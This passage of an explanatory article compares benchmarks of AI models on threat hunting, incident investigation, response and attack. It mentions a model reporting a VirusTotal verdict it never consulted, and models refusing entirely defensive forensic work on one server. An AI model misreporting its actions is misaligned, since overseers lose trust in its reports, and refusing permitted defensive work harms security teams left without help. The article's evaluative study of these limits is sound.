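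Other researchers treat this later stage as a task of its own. *APTInvestBench* starts each investigation with a queue of three alerts, and the model has to work out which, if any, are not false alarms and belong to the incident. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) assumes that the analyst already has an alert or another pointer to particular log lines. Its 51 scenarios have hand-checked labels. Simbian's test combines the two stages. A model has to find its own lead, as in hunting, and is then marked on completeness, as in an investigation, so a model that can do only one of these gets a low score.

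A fail means that a model isn't ready to hunt for threats alone, and with recall this low, that conclusion is hard to dispute. The same model could still be useful to an analyst who checks its findings. If Opus 4.6 reliably found one real lead for $18, with few false alarms, many teams would be glad to have it.

### The missing human score

Neither the paper's abstract nor Simbian's announcement gives a score for a human analyst. The omission matters because Kumar compares models with people on attack but not on defence. He says that models attack better than most humans but fail at defence, where failing means falling short of a mark that Simbian chose. If most people would also fail Simbian's test, a model could fail it and still defend better than most people.

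Many human analysts would probably fail this test. An analyst would have to find at least half of the malicious events under every tactic and submit the exact time of each, with 50 queries, an unfamiliar network and no list of detection rules. Most analysts have never had to report their work this way, and they would tend to stop once they understood the attack. But an experienced hunter would bring habits that the models seem to have lacked, such as working through the tactics in order. A hunter allowed to bring a personal collection of saved searches might do very well, since those searches would overlap with the Sigma rules behind the answer key.

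Kumar told MSSP Alert that 4.49% was "shocking", given that models now score close to 100% on well-known tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Those tests have one correct answer per question, so a perfect score is a realistic goal. The highest realistic score on Simbian's test is unknown. The models are far behind good analysts if those analysts average 60%, but if the analysts average 6%, Opus 4.6 is nearly their equal and the pass mark is far beyond what any SOC achieves today.

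Finding out would not be very expensive. Simbian could give ten experienced hunters a few campaigns each, with the same briefing, the same 50 queries and a tool for submitting timestamps in bulk. Without the tool, copying out hundreds of timestamps by hand would test their patience more than their skill. The models should have it too. A second group could work without the query limit, which would show how much of the difficulty the limit causes.

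Simbian's scores also date from April 2026, and AI models have improved quickly since then. Later work has tested other defensive tasks. Kassianik and colleagues cited Simbian's paper in July but used Splunk's investigation exercise for their own defensive test, and the threat-intelligence company GreyNoise has compared 46 models on detecting attacks and on forensics in its AI Cyber Index. Neither result can be compared with the 4.49%, because the tasks and scoring differ. To measure progress on this kind of hunting, Simbian or someone with access to its campaigns would have to run newer models on the same 26 campaigns, with the same query limit and answer key.

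## The model and the software built around it

Simbian's results support the claim that a leading model fails at threat hunting when it works alone. They don't show that AI in general fails at it, and Simbian doesn't say so. Kumar told MSSP Alert that the models "failed miserably out of the box" and that the industry must learn to add "outside intelligence", by which he meant a harness. Some press coverage left out this qualification, including NewsMobile's headline, which was about AI in general.

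The models ran in a ReAct loop, a small harness that is close to the least software an agent can have. A SOC that bought a hunting product would get much more, and whether that product would also fail depends on what the extra software adds.

### What a harness would change in a hunt

Black Hat MEA lists the parts that Simbian thinks a bare model lacks, including context about users and machines, "deterministic retrieval" (searches that run the same way every time), a structured procedure, cost controls, and checks that keep the agent testing its hypotheses. The hunt for upd.exe, the password-stealing program in the earlier example, shows roughly what each part would do.

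Facts about the organisation help settle whether an odd event is innocent. *Threats Redefine Security Context* (Pandagle, 2026) reports Kumar's example of a login from the other side of the world, which is harmless if the user is travelling. Suppose someone later uses the password that upd.exe stole to log in to a file server. The login looks like hundreds of others, but it would stand out if the harness could supply the fact that the password's owner was on leave. Such facts might also help with Collection, where Opus 4.6 scored only 25%. Copying 4,000 files into one folder may be routine for an accountant at the end of the quarter but very strange for a receptionist. Mitchell reported in *Simbian launches AI platform for unified cyber ops* (2026) that Simbian's Context Lake covers what normal behaviour looks like at each customer.

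Fixed searches would replace some of the queries the model has to invent. The software might run 300 tested searches before the model starts, then give the model the matches to judge. It could also submit the timestamps of the records the model judges malicious.

A set procedure makes the agent work through the hunt in order, for instance one MITRE tactic after another. With 50 queries and 13 tactics, that allows three or four queries per tactic, fewer than the five that the model in the illustration used on a single theft. A harness could give each tactic to a separate agent with its own 50 queries, but its score would not be comparable with those of the eleven models.

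The check before stopping is probably the easiest part to build. When the model signals that it has finished, the software checks whether it has searched for every tactic and, if not, makes it continue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early, so a few lines of code might have raised their scores. The software should also check the model's reports of its own actions. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, warns that a model may report a verdict from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, without having consulted it. Software that keeps its own record of the tools the model used can catch this.

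Cost controls matter because more computation doesn't reliably improve the result. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort on a log analysis task. Higher effort often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score. A harness might therefore give the routine counting to a cheap model such as Gemini 3 Flash and use Opus 4.6 only for the doubtful cases.

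### Simbian's 95%

Kumar blames the models' failure on the noisy evidence that defenders work with, and says a harness can make up for it. His evidence is one sentence in Simbian's announcement, a claim that the company reached 95% accuracy "in production enterprise environments" by "following some of these techniques". Simbian was still making the argument in June, when Infosec Conferences (2026) listed a Simbian webinar on the benchmark, which by then covered twelve models. The webinar's message was "Your SOC needs AI, but standalone LLMs are not the answer."

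Simbian didn't say what the 95% measures. Six weeks before the announcement, Kumar had told Pandagle, "We have seen 95% accuracy from AI to identify false positives," which is a figure for sorting alerts. The April figure may well be the same one, since few customers had access to Simbian's hunting agent that spring.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of either job, because attacks are rare. If a SOC gets 500 alarms overnight and ten are real attacks, software that dismissed all 500 would be right 490 times, making it 98% accurate, but it would miss every attack. An agent with 95% accuracy would get 25 alarms wrong, and those could include all ten attacks.

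The same problem is worse in a log hunt. If 1,000 of a campaign's 100,000 records are malicious, a model that flags nothing classifies 99% of the records correctly but has a recall of zero. Most of the models that failed Simbian's test probably classified more than 95% of the records correctly. The 90-point difference between Simbian's 95% and Opus 4.6's 4.49% therefore does not show how much the harness helped.

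Simbian doesn't say in the announcement how many customers or cases the figure is based on, or who decided whether the agent was right. It has a good reason not to publish its customers' security data, but it could run its hunting agent on its own benchmark and publish the score. Neither the announcement nor the abstract by Chona and colleagues reports such a run.

The benchmark would suit only part of Simbian's product. The Context Lake would hold little, because the lab machines come with no past cases or staff leave to record. The benchmark could test the rest of the harness, but fixed searches that included the Sigma rules could pass without the model. Simbian would have to run the searches with no model as a comparison, then add the other parts one at a time.

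### The 2025 test inside Simbian's agent

Simbian's June 2025 test did put models inside its harness, but for guided investigations. Security Today's *First LLM Benchmark Provides Vendors and SOC Teams Needed Guidance* (2025) describes 100 attack scenarios, some based on the past behaviour of known groups such as Lapsus$. Each began with an alert, and the agent had to decide whether it was real, find the evidence, answer questions about that evidence, summarise what the attacker had done and respond.

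Simbian wrote that the models, which scored 61% to 67%, could do the work "as long as there was a solid framework" to break each investigation into clearly defined tasks. It gave no scores for the same models without the framework, so the framework's effect on the scores is unknown.

Security Today reports that some models struggled in the first runs and needed better prompts and a fallback for when code-writing agents failed. This suggests that the details of a harness matter, but it also means that Simbian adjusted the harness after seeing the models' test results, which tends to inflate the final scores. According to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark* (2025), Simbian also used the benchmark privately to test its own agent and planned to open more of it to the public.

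The spread of only six points between models from four companies could mean that much of their performance came from the harness, or that the models were about equally good. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 sometimes beat the newer Sonnet 3.7 and 4.0. Security Today suggests that later training for software engineering may have made the newer models worse at security. Another possibility is that Simbian had written its prompts to suit the older model.

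Even with an alert to start from and a harness around it, Simbian's agent completed only 72% of the work when set to make extra effort. The best human analysts in a contest, who also used Simbian's product, scored between 73% and 85%. Simbian also announced that its agent had beaten 95% of the contest's 100-plus analysts, but that figure refers to its rank rather than its accuracy.

### Evidence from outside Simbian

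Elastic has made the before-and-after comparison that Simbian's figures lack. In its own SOC, the share of alerts that AI judged correctly rose from 60% to 92% with the same model after Elastic gave its agents the investigation guide for the detection rule behind each alert, data on how risky each user was, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. Elastic sells the tools it used, so it has an interest similar to Simbian's. A threat hunter would gain less from these additions, because two of the three depend on knowing which rule triggered an alert, and a hunt starts without an alert.

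Researchers at three American universities used a benchmark called CyberTeam to test whether it helps to have a model follow set steps. They presented their paper, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In CyberTeam, the model works through tasks in order, and for each one it uses some of nine modules, for jobs such as extracting names from a text or looking up reference documents. The researchers compared this with three open-ended ways of prompting: showing the model worked examples, asking it to reason step by step, and asking it to explore several lines of reasoning.

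All eleven models they tested did better with the set steps on each of five tasks in the response stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gained between 2 and 11 points over its best open-ended result. Its score rose from 90.5 to 92.7 out of 100 on recommending response plans and from 77.6 to 88.7 on writing code to patch a flaw. The gain was larger, over 20%, on working out the order of events in an attack, and smaller on tasks that don't depend on earlier ones.

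Some of this improvement may come from the lookups rather than the order of the steps. When prompted only to reason step by step about LockBit, a type of ransomware, GPT-5.1 had no new facts to work from and gave generic advice about isolating machines and checking backups. With the modules, it retrieved an official alert about LockBit and based its plan on that.

CyberTeam's results carry over to log hunting only in part, because the models it tested read threat reports and database entries. In one example, the input is a paragraph saying that an email attachment launched a PowerShell script and that the attacker then took passwords from LSASS. The model in the upd.exe illustration needed five queries to establish nearly the same facts. CyberTeam also tested robustness by garbling or rewording parts of the text, but this doesn't reproduce a hunter's difficulty, which is the tens of thousands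 of legible records of innocent activity.

In work closer to hunting, the agent has to find things for itself. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, built five web applications with a total of 118 known flaws. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, look for the flaws from outside, without the source code. The table shows their combined results for the five applications.

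| Set-up | Flaws found | Share of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction, with a command line and web requests | 17 | 14% |
| The same, plus professional testing tools | 36 | 31% |
| Testing tools plus a set method | 83 | 70% |
| A set method with fixed code confirming each flaw, no testing tools | 68 | 58% |

The set method gives each type of flaw its own agent, which works through every address where the application accepts requests. For example, to check whether one user can read another's data, the agent keeps two accounts logged in, requests the first user's data from the second account, and reports a flaw only if the reply contains that data. The method more than doubled the number of flaws found with the same tools.

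The paper's abstract gives much lower shares for the two set-ups without a method, 4–8% and 10–19%. The upper ends match the totals for the first two applications alone (4 and 10 flaws out of 53), so the abstract may date from before the other three applications were ready. Dahiya and colleagues work at SuperIntel, which developed the method, and they built the applications themselves, so the method may suit these flaws unusually well.

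Their results show that the model matters a good deal too, though they conclude that method matters more than the size of the model. Using the same method, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws to Claude Code's 83, and reported another 45 that didn't exist. On the application with the most flaws, it found ten, while Claude Code found 18 with tools and no method. In longer runs, Gemini lost track of the procedure and began testing at random. A better model may also need less structure. After a few days with Anthropic's newer model Fable, the security training organisation SANS found that Fable needed less detailed prompts and simpler loops, though SANS still maintained that "The Harness Matters More Than the Model".

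Dahiya and colleagues break down the results of the version with fixed confirmation for two applications. That version found all 30 flaws in some categories and none of the 23 flaws in the others. A hunting agent that missed whole MITRE tactics in this way would fail Simbian's test.

Working through a complete list should also help in a log hunt, where the list could be of tactics, machines or user accounts. Confirming a find is harder to transfer to logs. A web application's reply to a test shows whether the attack worked, but a log database returns the same kind of row for a theft as for a backup. Dahiya and colleagues say their tests don't capture noisy company logs. Criminals can also benefit, because they too probe web applications from outside and can build their own harnesses.

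## How models do on other tests of cyber defence

Leading models do much better on other tests of defence than on Simbian's. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a test of guided investigation. In another test, Opus 4.6 scored 78% at finding what an intruder had left on a hacked server, though it flagged fewer than one in twenty malicious events in Simbian's test. Most of these other tests give the model something to start from, such as a question, an alert or a selection of log lines. Scores tend to drop when the model has to decide where to look.

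### Answering questions about an attack

The 93.9% comes from Kassianik and colleagues, who tested models on the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS v1). It contains the logs of two attacks on a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises. In one, a group defaces the company's website, and in the other, Cerber ransomware infects its computers. Each model went through the 31 scored questions, worth a total of 10,300 points, three times. The models searched the logs with Splunk's tools and could also look a few things up elsewhere, with at most five web searches per question. A filter blocked published solutions.

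Two features make this easier than an investigation in a real SOC. Hints let a model try again for fewer points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.8% of the questions correctly but earned 91.4% of the points, presumably because it needed hints for some of them. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also supplied the answers to earlier questions. If one question asks for the address of the attacker's server and the next asks which file came from it, a model that got the address wrong still starts the second question with the right one. In a real investigation nobody corrects an early mistake, and it can misdirect all the later work.

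Memorised answers are a bigger problem. Kassianik and colleagues checked for them by testing six of the models without tools. In one version the models saw only the question, and in the other they also saw the earlier answers.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | With the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
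| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs. The full test also supplied the earlier answers, so it is fairer to compare its scores with the middle column. Access to the logs added only 19 points to Opus 4.8's score but 68 to Fable 5's.

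Assuming each model kept every point it could earn without tools, Opus 4.8 had 25.2 percentage points left to earn and got 19.1 of them (76%) from the logs. By the same calculation, Fable 5 got 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra 87%, and Opus 4.8 drops from first of the six models to fourth. These figures are rough, since each model did the version without tools only once and some answers can be guessed from the wording of the question. But they are still high, so several models can clearly find things in security logs when a question tells them what to find.

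Small differences between the models' scores on this test mean little. Kassianik and colleagues repeated it with the three GPT-5.6 models in late July, after their account passed a stage of OpenAI's user verification, and all three scored 12 to 14 points lower. The researchers don't claim to know why, since OpenAI's systems may also have changed in the meantime.

### Whether spending more helps

Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on Cybench, a set of 39 attacking challenges from capture-the-flag contests. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 94.1%. Fable 5 scored zero because it refused on every attempt, so its score reflects Anthropic's safeguards and not the model's ability.

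The researchers concluded that extra spending raises scores more on attack than on defence. They rescored the finished runs, counting every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure, and compared the result with the full score.

| Model | Attack: $0.80 limit → full run | Defence: $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
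| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit the conclusion, but the other two gained more on defence. DeepSeek v4 Pro's result can be disregarded because its attack runs were limited to $0.75 from the start, so they couldn't show any gain above $0.80.

The pattern for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may only reflect how much room each model had to improve. Opus 4.8 was already at 91.3% on defence for under $0.80, and GPT-5.5 was at 91.5% on attack, so neither could gain much there. With the extra money, Opus 4.8 gained about 42% of the points it was still missing on attack and 30% on defence, while GPT-5.5 gained about 30% and 27%. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the only clear case, with 43% on attack and nothing on defence.

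Kassianik and colleagues also tested this model with double the spending limit per defence question, $4.20 instead of $2.10. Its score rose by less than one point, and its total bill fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so it hardly used the larger allowance. A separate limit on the number of messages also cut off 14 of its 93 attempts. The experiment shows that a bigger budget didn't help this model, but not whether more work on each question would.

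The number of tool calls is more informative. Fable 5 made about three per defence question and Opus 4.8 made six or seven, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 48 and scored 73%. The researchers think extra money on BOTS v1 often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important field. Weaker models may also search more because they are stuck, so forcing a model to make fewer calls wouldn't necessarily improve it.

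Good results on this kind of work are fairly cheap. One pass through all 31 questions with Opus 4.8 cost $9.60, or about 31 cents per question. That doesn't include the cost of running Splunk or of an analyst's time to check the answers.

### Judging log lines that someone has already picked out

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, a paper from June 2026, tests a narrower skill. Researchers from the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google built a dataset called AuditBench and gave five leading models the relevant stretch of log. The models had to do one of four jobs: decide whether an alert was real, find how an attacker had arranged to keep access to the machine, find moves to other machines, or find the theft of data.

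The researchers recorded 25 of the 51 scenarios themselves and took the other 26 from public logs released by DARPA, the American military research agency. Fifteen of the scenarios contained no attack. Simbian's test had no such scenarios, because Simbian built every campaign from recorded attacks. Most of a SOC's days are ordinary, so it needs to know how a model behaves on them.

Several models did well at spotting stolen data, with few false alarms. In the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that they based these reports on strange names and bursts of activity, which are both common in the logs of healthy computers. When a model identified a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate.

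Larger models didn't always beat smaller ones. Tidying the logs first helped some models with every job. In one scenario, the researchers' software reduced 1.78 million raw log lines to 3,189 that recorded what each program had done to a file or connection. A security operations centre could do the same before paying for a model to read its logs.

These models were too suspicious, while the models in Simbian's test flagged very few events, even though wrong flags apparently carried no penalty. One possible explanation is that models find it easier to call a record malicious when it is in front of them than to find and submit it. That would suggest the low scores in Simbian's test came more from poor searching and reporting than from poor judgement. This is only a suggestion, because the two groups of models may differ in other ways.

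ExCyTIn-Bench (2025) is closer to Simbian's setup. The model answers questions about an incident by querying a database of logs from Microsoft services such as the Azure cloud. Its designers linked related log entries into a graph and derived the questions from the links. For example, if a graph links an alert to a program and the program to a user account, a question might give the alert and ask for the account.

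In a June 2025 headline, Security Boulevard called Simbian's earlier test of SOC work the industry's first benchmark. ExCyTIn-Bench appeared a month later, nine months before Simbian's April 2026 test, so the April test wasn't the first to have models query a database of security logs. Chona and colleagues could more plausibly claim that leaving out the questions was new.

### Threat hunting in Cisco's Sec-ACE

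On 2 December 2026, the networking and security company Cisco released a much broader test. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 tasks in attack, defence and repair, and a public ranking of 28 models. The agent for attack and defence tasks works in a ReAct loop, as Simbian's did, but it has a command line and can handle files. A model could therefore write a script that searches an entire log and saves every match, which would remove much of the repetitive work from a hunt.

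The scores, which date from 10 November, appear in 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

| Kind of task | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 850 challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Breaking into live, vulnerable systems | 229 systems | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating incidents | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
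| Fixing flaws | 178 flaws | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

*GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the live systems reproduce 97 real flaws, including the one that let attackers steal data from the American credit agency Equifax in 2017. The investigations range from examining phishing campaigns to retracing an attacker's steps through Windows logs. Even the most capable models correctly answered only 64.3% of the questions about hunting for threats in Windows logs.

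That figure is the closest thing to a later score on Simbian's task, but it isn't very close, because hunting questions contain clues. A question about which account the attacker created reveals that the attacker created one, and roughly which type of event to look for. Simbian's models weren't even told how many attacks there were. Even so, Cisco's 64.3% is well below the 76.6% for investigations as a whole, so hunting seems to be one of the harder parts of defensive work even with a question to guide it.

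Sec-ACE can't easily show whether a model is better at attack or defence. Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because their developers refuse such tasks or don't offer the model for them. Those ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores. A likely reason is that developers put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models, which also investigate best.

More expensive models didn't always do better in this test either. The average cost of a capture-the-flag challenge ranged from six cents to $3.84, and Antipov reports that the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of them, more than any of the three most expensive models. Cisco has tested defence much less thoroughly than attack. The 37 investigation scenarios make up only 3% of the tasks, and the developers plan to add more.

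### Responding to a break-in

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cleaning up after an intruder, a job that the other benchmarks mostly leave out. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into ten of their own cloud servers and copied each server's disk. They gave 23 models the copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to report what the intruder had done, which weaknesses the server had, and how to repair it.

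In SecRespond, the alerts covered only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions. The rest had left traces on the disk, such as an altered settings file, which the model had to find without an alert to guide it.

Security experts drew up 280 checkpoints, one for each thing a good investigator should find. A model could earn three points per checkpoint for detection (finding the problem, backing it with evidence and identifying its cause) and two for its repair plan. Three AI models marked the reports, and the researchers averaged their marks. A human expert who graded a sample without seeing those marks differed by more than one point on 2% of the checkpoints.

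Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair. Opus 4.6 followed with 78.2% and 58.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers.

This last result sounds worse than it is, because completing a server requires full marks on every checkpoint, and each server has 28 on average. A model with a 95% chance of full marks on each checkpoint, independently of the others, would complete a server only about one time in four. Like Simbian's pass mark, this requirement doesn't show how close a model came. GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection on a server that the attackers had entered through Log4j, a flaw so famous that the models knew it well.

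But it scored only 33.3% for repair on the same server. Every model was better at detection than at repair. A typical plan correctly stops the malicious program and deletes its file, but it doesn't check that the company's website still works or change the stolen passwords, which the intruder can use to get back in.

The models also did worse on less obvious traces. They averaged 75.4% at detecting the intruder's files, programs and network connections, but 58.8% at detecting persistence, the arrangements that let an intruder survive a restart or a clean-up. One example is a hidden task that downloads the malicious program again every night. Alerts often lead straight to the malicious program, but finding the hidden task may require searching the whole disk. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely did so unless something prompted them to.

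The models did well, though, compared with the software that companies use now. A conventional scanner working from the same disks scored 43.6% on the intruder's files, programs and connections and 2.1% on persistence, where the weakest model scored 38.4%. The scanner looks for known patterns and doesn't try to reconstruct an attack. This comparison is a better guide to whether a model would be useful to a SOC than the fact that no model got a perfect score.

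Wang and colleagues then gave some of the models written instructions based on an incident response team's routines. The instructions described how to investigate in general and did not mention the ten servers. Opus 4.7's scores for persistence rose from 68% to 88% in detection and from 49% to 75% in repair. This supports Simbian's argument that a set procedure helps and, unlike Simbian's 95%, can be compared with the same model's score without the procedure. Alibaba also has an interest in the result, since the routines came from a product that its customers use.

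The instructions didn't always help. The detection score of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. The researchers think it worked through the listed categories and then stopped, missing traces that didn't fit any of them. A hunting agent with a checklist of MITRE tactics could fail the same way.

Refusals affected this test as well, although the work was entirely defensive. Opus 4.7 refused every time to examine a server infected by a self-spreading software package, so its average covers only the other nine. If the refusals counted as zero, as they would for a company with a live intruder, Opus 4.7 would fall from first place to seventh.

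### Writing detection rules and fixing flaws

In CTI-REALM, Microsoft's test of how well agents write detection rules, the agent reads a threat report, looks through the available logs, tries out queries and turns them into a rule. The tasks cover Linux computers, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Azure's service for running applications in containers. Microsoft scores each stage separately, so a developer can tell whether a bad rule came from misreading the report or from a faulty query. Developers can't tell this from Simbian's published scores.

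One practical advantage of having today's models write rules, rather than hunt unsupervised, is that an analyst can test a rule on old logs before switching it on. When a model misses an attack during a hunt, the analyst has nothing to check. A good rule also keeps working without the model.

One advantage of testing models on fixing flaws is that a tester can run the repaired program. The 178 flaws in Sec-ACE come from real software, including pip, which installs packages for the programming language Python. An AI judge accepted 74.7% of Fable 5.1's patches after comparing them with the published descriptions of the flaws. Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known exploit still works on the patched program and whether the program passes its developers' own tests. These checks matter because an AI judge may accept a patch that looks right but doesn't work.

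Even here, a lot depends on what the model is told at the start. Many patching tests tell the agent what the flaw is or where it is, so it only has to repair it. *CWE-bench* (2026) gives the agent a real project into which the researchers have inserted a flaw, and the agent must find the flaw and fix it without internet access. The test covers 185 types of weakness. A patch counts only if it removes the flaw and the software still works, because blocking one known exploit might leave others open, and an agent could remove a flaw in a login page by disabling logins.

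### Why the scores are so much higher than Simbian's

| Test | What the model starts with | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simbian's test | A briefing about the threat | The timestamp of each malicious event | 4.49% of events |
| BOTS v1 (Kassianik and colleagues) | A question, usually with earlier answers | Correct answers, minus the cost of hints | 93.9% |
| AuditBench (*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*) | An alert or selected log lines | Correct verdicts and details, with false alarms reported | No overall score; strongest on data theft |
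| Sec-ACE, all investigations (商傳媒) | A question | Correct answers | 76.6% |
| Sec-ACE, hunting in Windows logs (Antipov) | A question | Correct answers | 64.3% |
| SecRespond (Wang and colleagues) | Alerts for 30–40% of the attacker's actions | Findings and repairs on the experts' checklist | 79.0% detection, 65.7% repair |
| Sec-ACE, fixing flaws (Yang and Karbasi) | The vulnerable code | A patch that an AI judge accepts | 74.7% |

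SecRespond shows that progress can't be the main reason for the difference, even though most of the other results are for newer models than the spring 2026 ones Simbian tested. At least five of Simbian's models also took the SecRespond test: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2. They found almost nothing by Simbian's measure, but their detection scores on SecRespond ranged from 54.8% to 79.0%, meaning that each found more than half of what the experts were looking for on a hacked server.

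The task, the tools and the scoring were all easier on the models than in Simbian's test. Alerts gave the models a starting point. They worked in OpenCode, a full coding agent with a command line, instead of a loop with 50 database queries. A malicious program counted as one finding or a few, whereas Simbian counted every record the program had left. The published results don't show which of the three differences mattered most.

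SecRespond also shows roughly how much newer models improve on the same test. The detection score rose by 9 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and by 14 from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro. It rose by less than one point from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash. Gains of this size are useful, but several of them together would not raise a model's score from 4.49% to 93.9%.

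GLM 4.7 Flash came last of the 16 models on BOTS v1 but still earned 38.4% of the points. It solved only a quarter of the challenges in the attacking test, so it is unlikely to be a stronger model than Opus 4.6. Yet its score on BOTS v1 is more than eight times Opus 4.6's recall in Simbian's test, probably because of the questions, hints and supplied answers in BOTS v1, and perhaps some memory of the material.

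The best evidence for Simbian's view that hunting is a weakness comes from comparing scores within a single test, where the models and scoring stay the same. In Sec-ACE, the best score on hunting in Windows logs is 12 points below the best score on investigations overall. In SecRespond, models averaged 17 points less on hidden persistence than on the intruder's files, programs and connections. These moderate gaps suggest that models can hunt, but less well than they investigate.

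The improvement in models' hunting since April is harder to measure. Sec-ACE's 64.3% comes from newer models, which also had better tools and a question to answer, and any of these differences could account for much of the gap between the two tests' scores. Running Opus 4.6 on the same Windows questions would help separate them, and anyone could do this because Cisco has published its tasks and code. A score close to 64% would mean that newer models had added little and the gap came from the design of the tests, while a score of 30% would mean that models had become much better at hunting in about seven months.

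## The evidence that models attack better than most people

Kumar's claim that models attack better than "most humans" is trivially true if he means the general public, because most people wouldn't know how to begin breaking into a computer and even a model with a beginner's skills would beat them. The claim is much more significant if he means people who attack systems as a hobby or for a living. Models beat most teams in hacking contests, and the best models may find and exploit software flaws about as well as elite researchers. Testers have published plenty of scores for models on complete break-ins, but hardly any for people.

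### Which model Anthropic was describing

Kumar's source was Anthropic, whose claim was about finding and exploiting software flaws. In a later report on how criminals misuse its models, Anthropic said Mythos Preview did both at "a level approaching the most skilled human researchers". Both times, Anthropic ranked the model just below the best people. Some writers left out that exception when they repeated the claim. Kapoor and Zutshi, for example, wrote that Anthropic believed models had "surpassed most skilled humans".

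Simbian almost certainly didn't test Mythos Preview. MSSP Alert's list doesn't include the model, and a company that had tested a restricted model would very likely have mentioned it in its announcement. Kumar was therefore comparing how well one model attacks with how well another defends, which is valid only if Opus 4.6 and the other ten models attack nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

### How well the tested models attack

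The most useful result for Opus 4.6 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. Over ten attempts, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

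An office worker with no training would probably make no progress, so Opus 4.6 is better than most people if the comparison includes the untrained. A professional penetration tester might well get more than halfway. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours for the whole attack but gives no success rate for them, so the share of security staff that Opus 4.6 would beat is unknown.

Opus 4.6 does better on narrower tasks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, lists the model's score on CyberGym as 74%. In CyberGym, a model reads descriptions of 1,507 old software flaws and has to make the vulnerable program crash in each case. That takes skill, though an attacker usually needs to do more than crash a program.

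Google's models look weaker at attacking. Even with a set method to follow, Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer than half the flaws in the web applications that Dahiya and colleagues built. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Kumar's phrase "the same models" therefore covers models that probably differ a great deal in how well they attack.

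### Contests against human teams

Capture-the-flag contests allow the most direct comparison with people, because humans and AI agents can attempt the same challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a test of agents in 12 configurations, using new challenges from a live contest. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and its model fees were $96.32. The more advanced agents beat most human teams in about a fifth of the total working time.

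This is good evidence for Kumar's claim. The challenges were new, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The study is from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't depend on that model. But the software around the model mattered a lot. Agents that could plan far ahead and use interactive tools did best, while those with restricted tools stopped making progress early. Simbian gave its models only a simple loop, so comparing its scores with these contest results means comparing defenders that had minimal software with attackers that had good software.

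Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, entered its own agent in several contests in 2025. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) presents the results as proof that contests built from separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for well-designed agents. The agent won one contest, with 41 of 45 flags and a $50,000 prize. In others it came sixth of more than 1,200 teams, 21st of 635, and 21st of 163 in an event that pitted AI against people. In the largest contest, with 8,129 teams, its best position was 22nd. All of these places are well above the middle, but open contests tend to attract many beginners, and some teams give up after a few puzzles, so beating most entrants is easier than beating most professionals.

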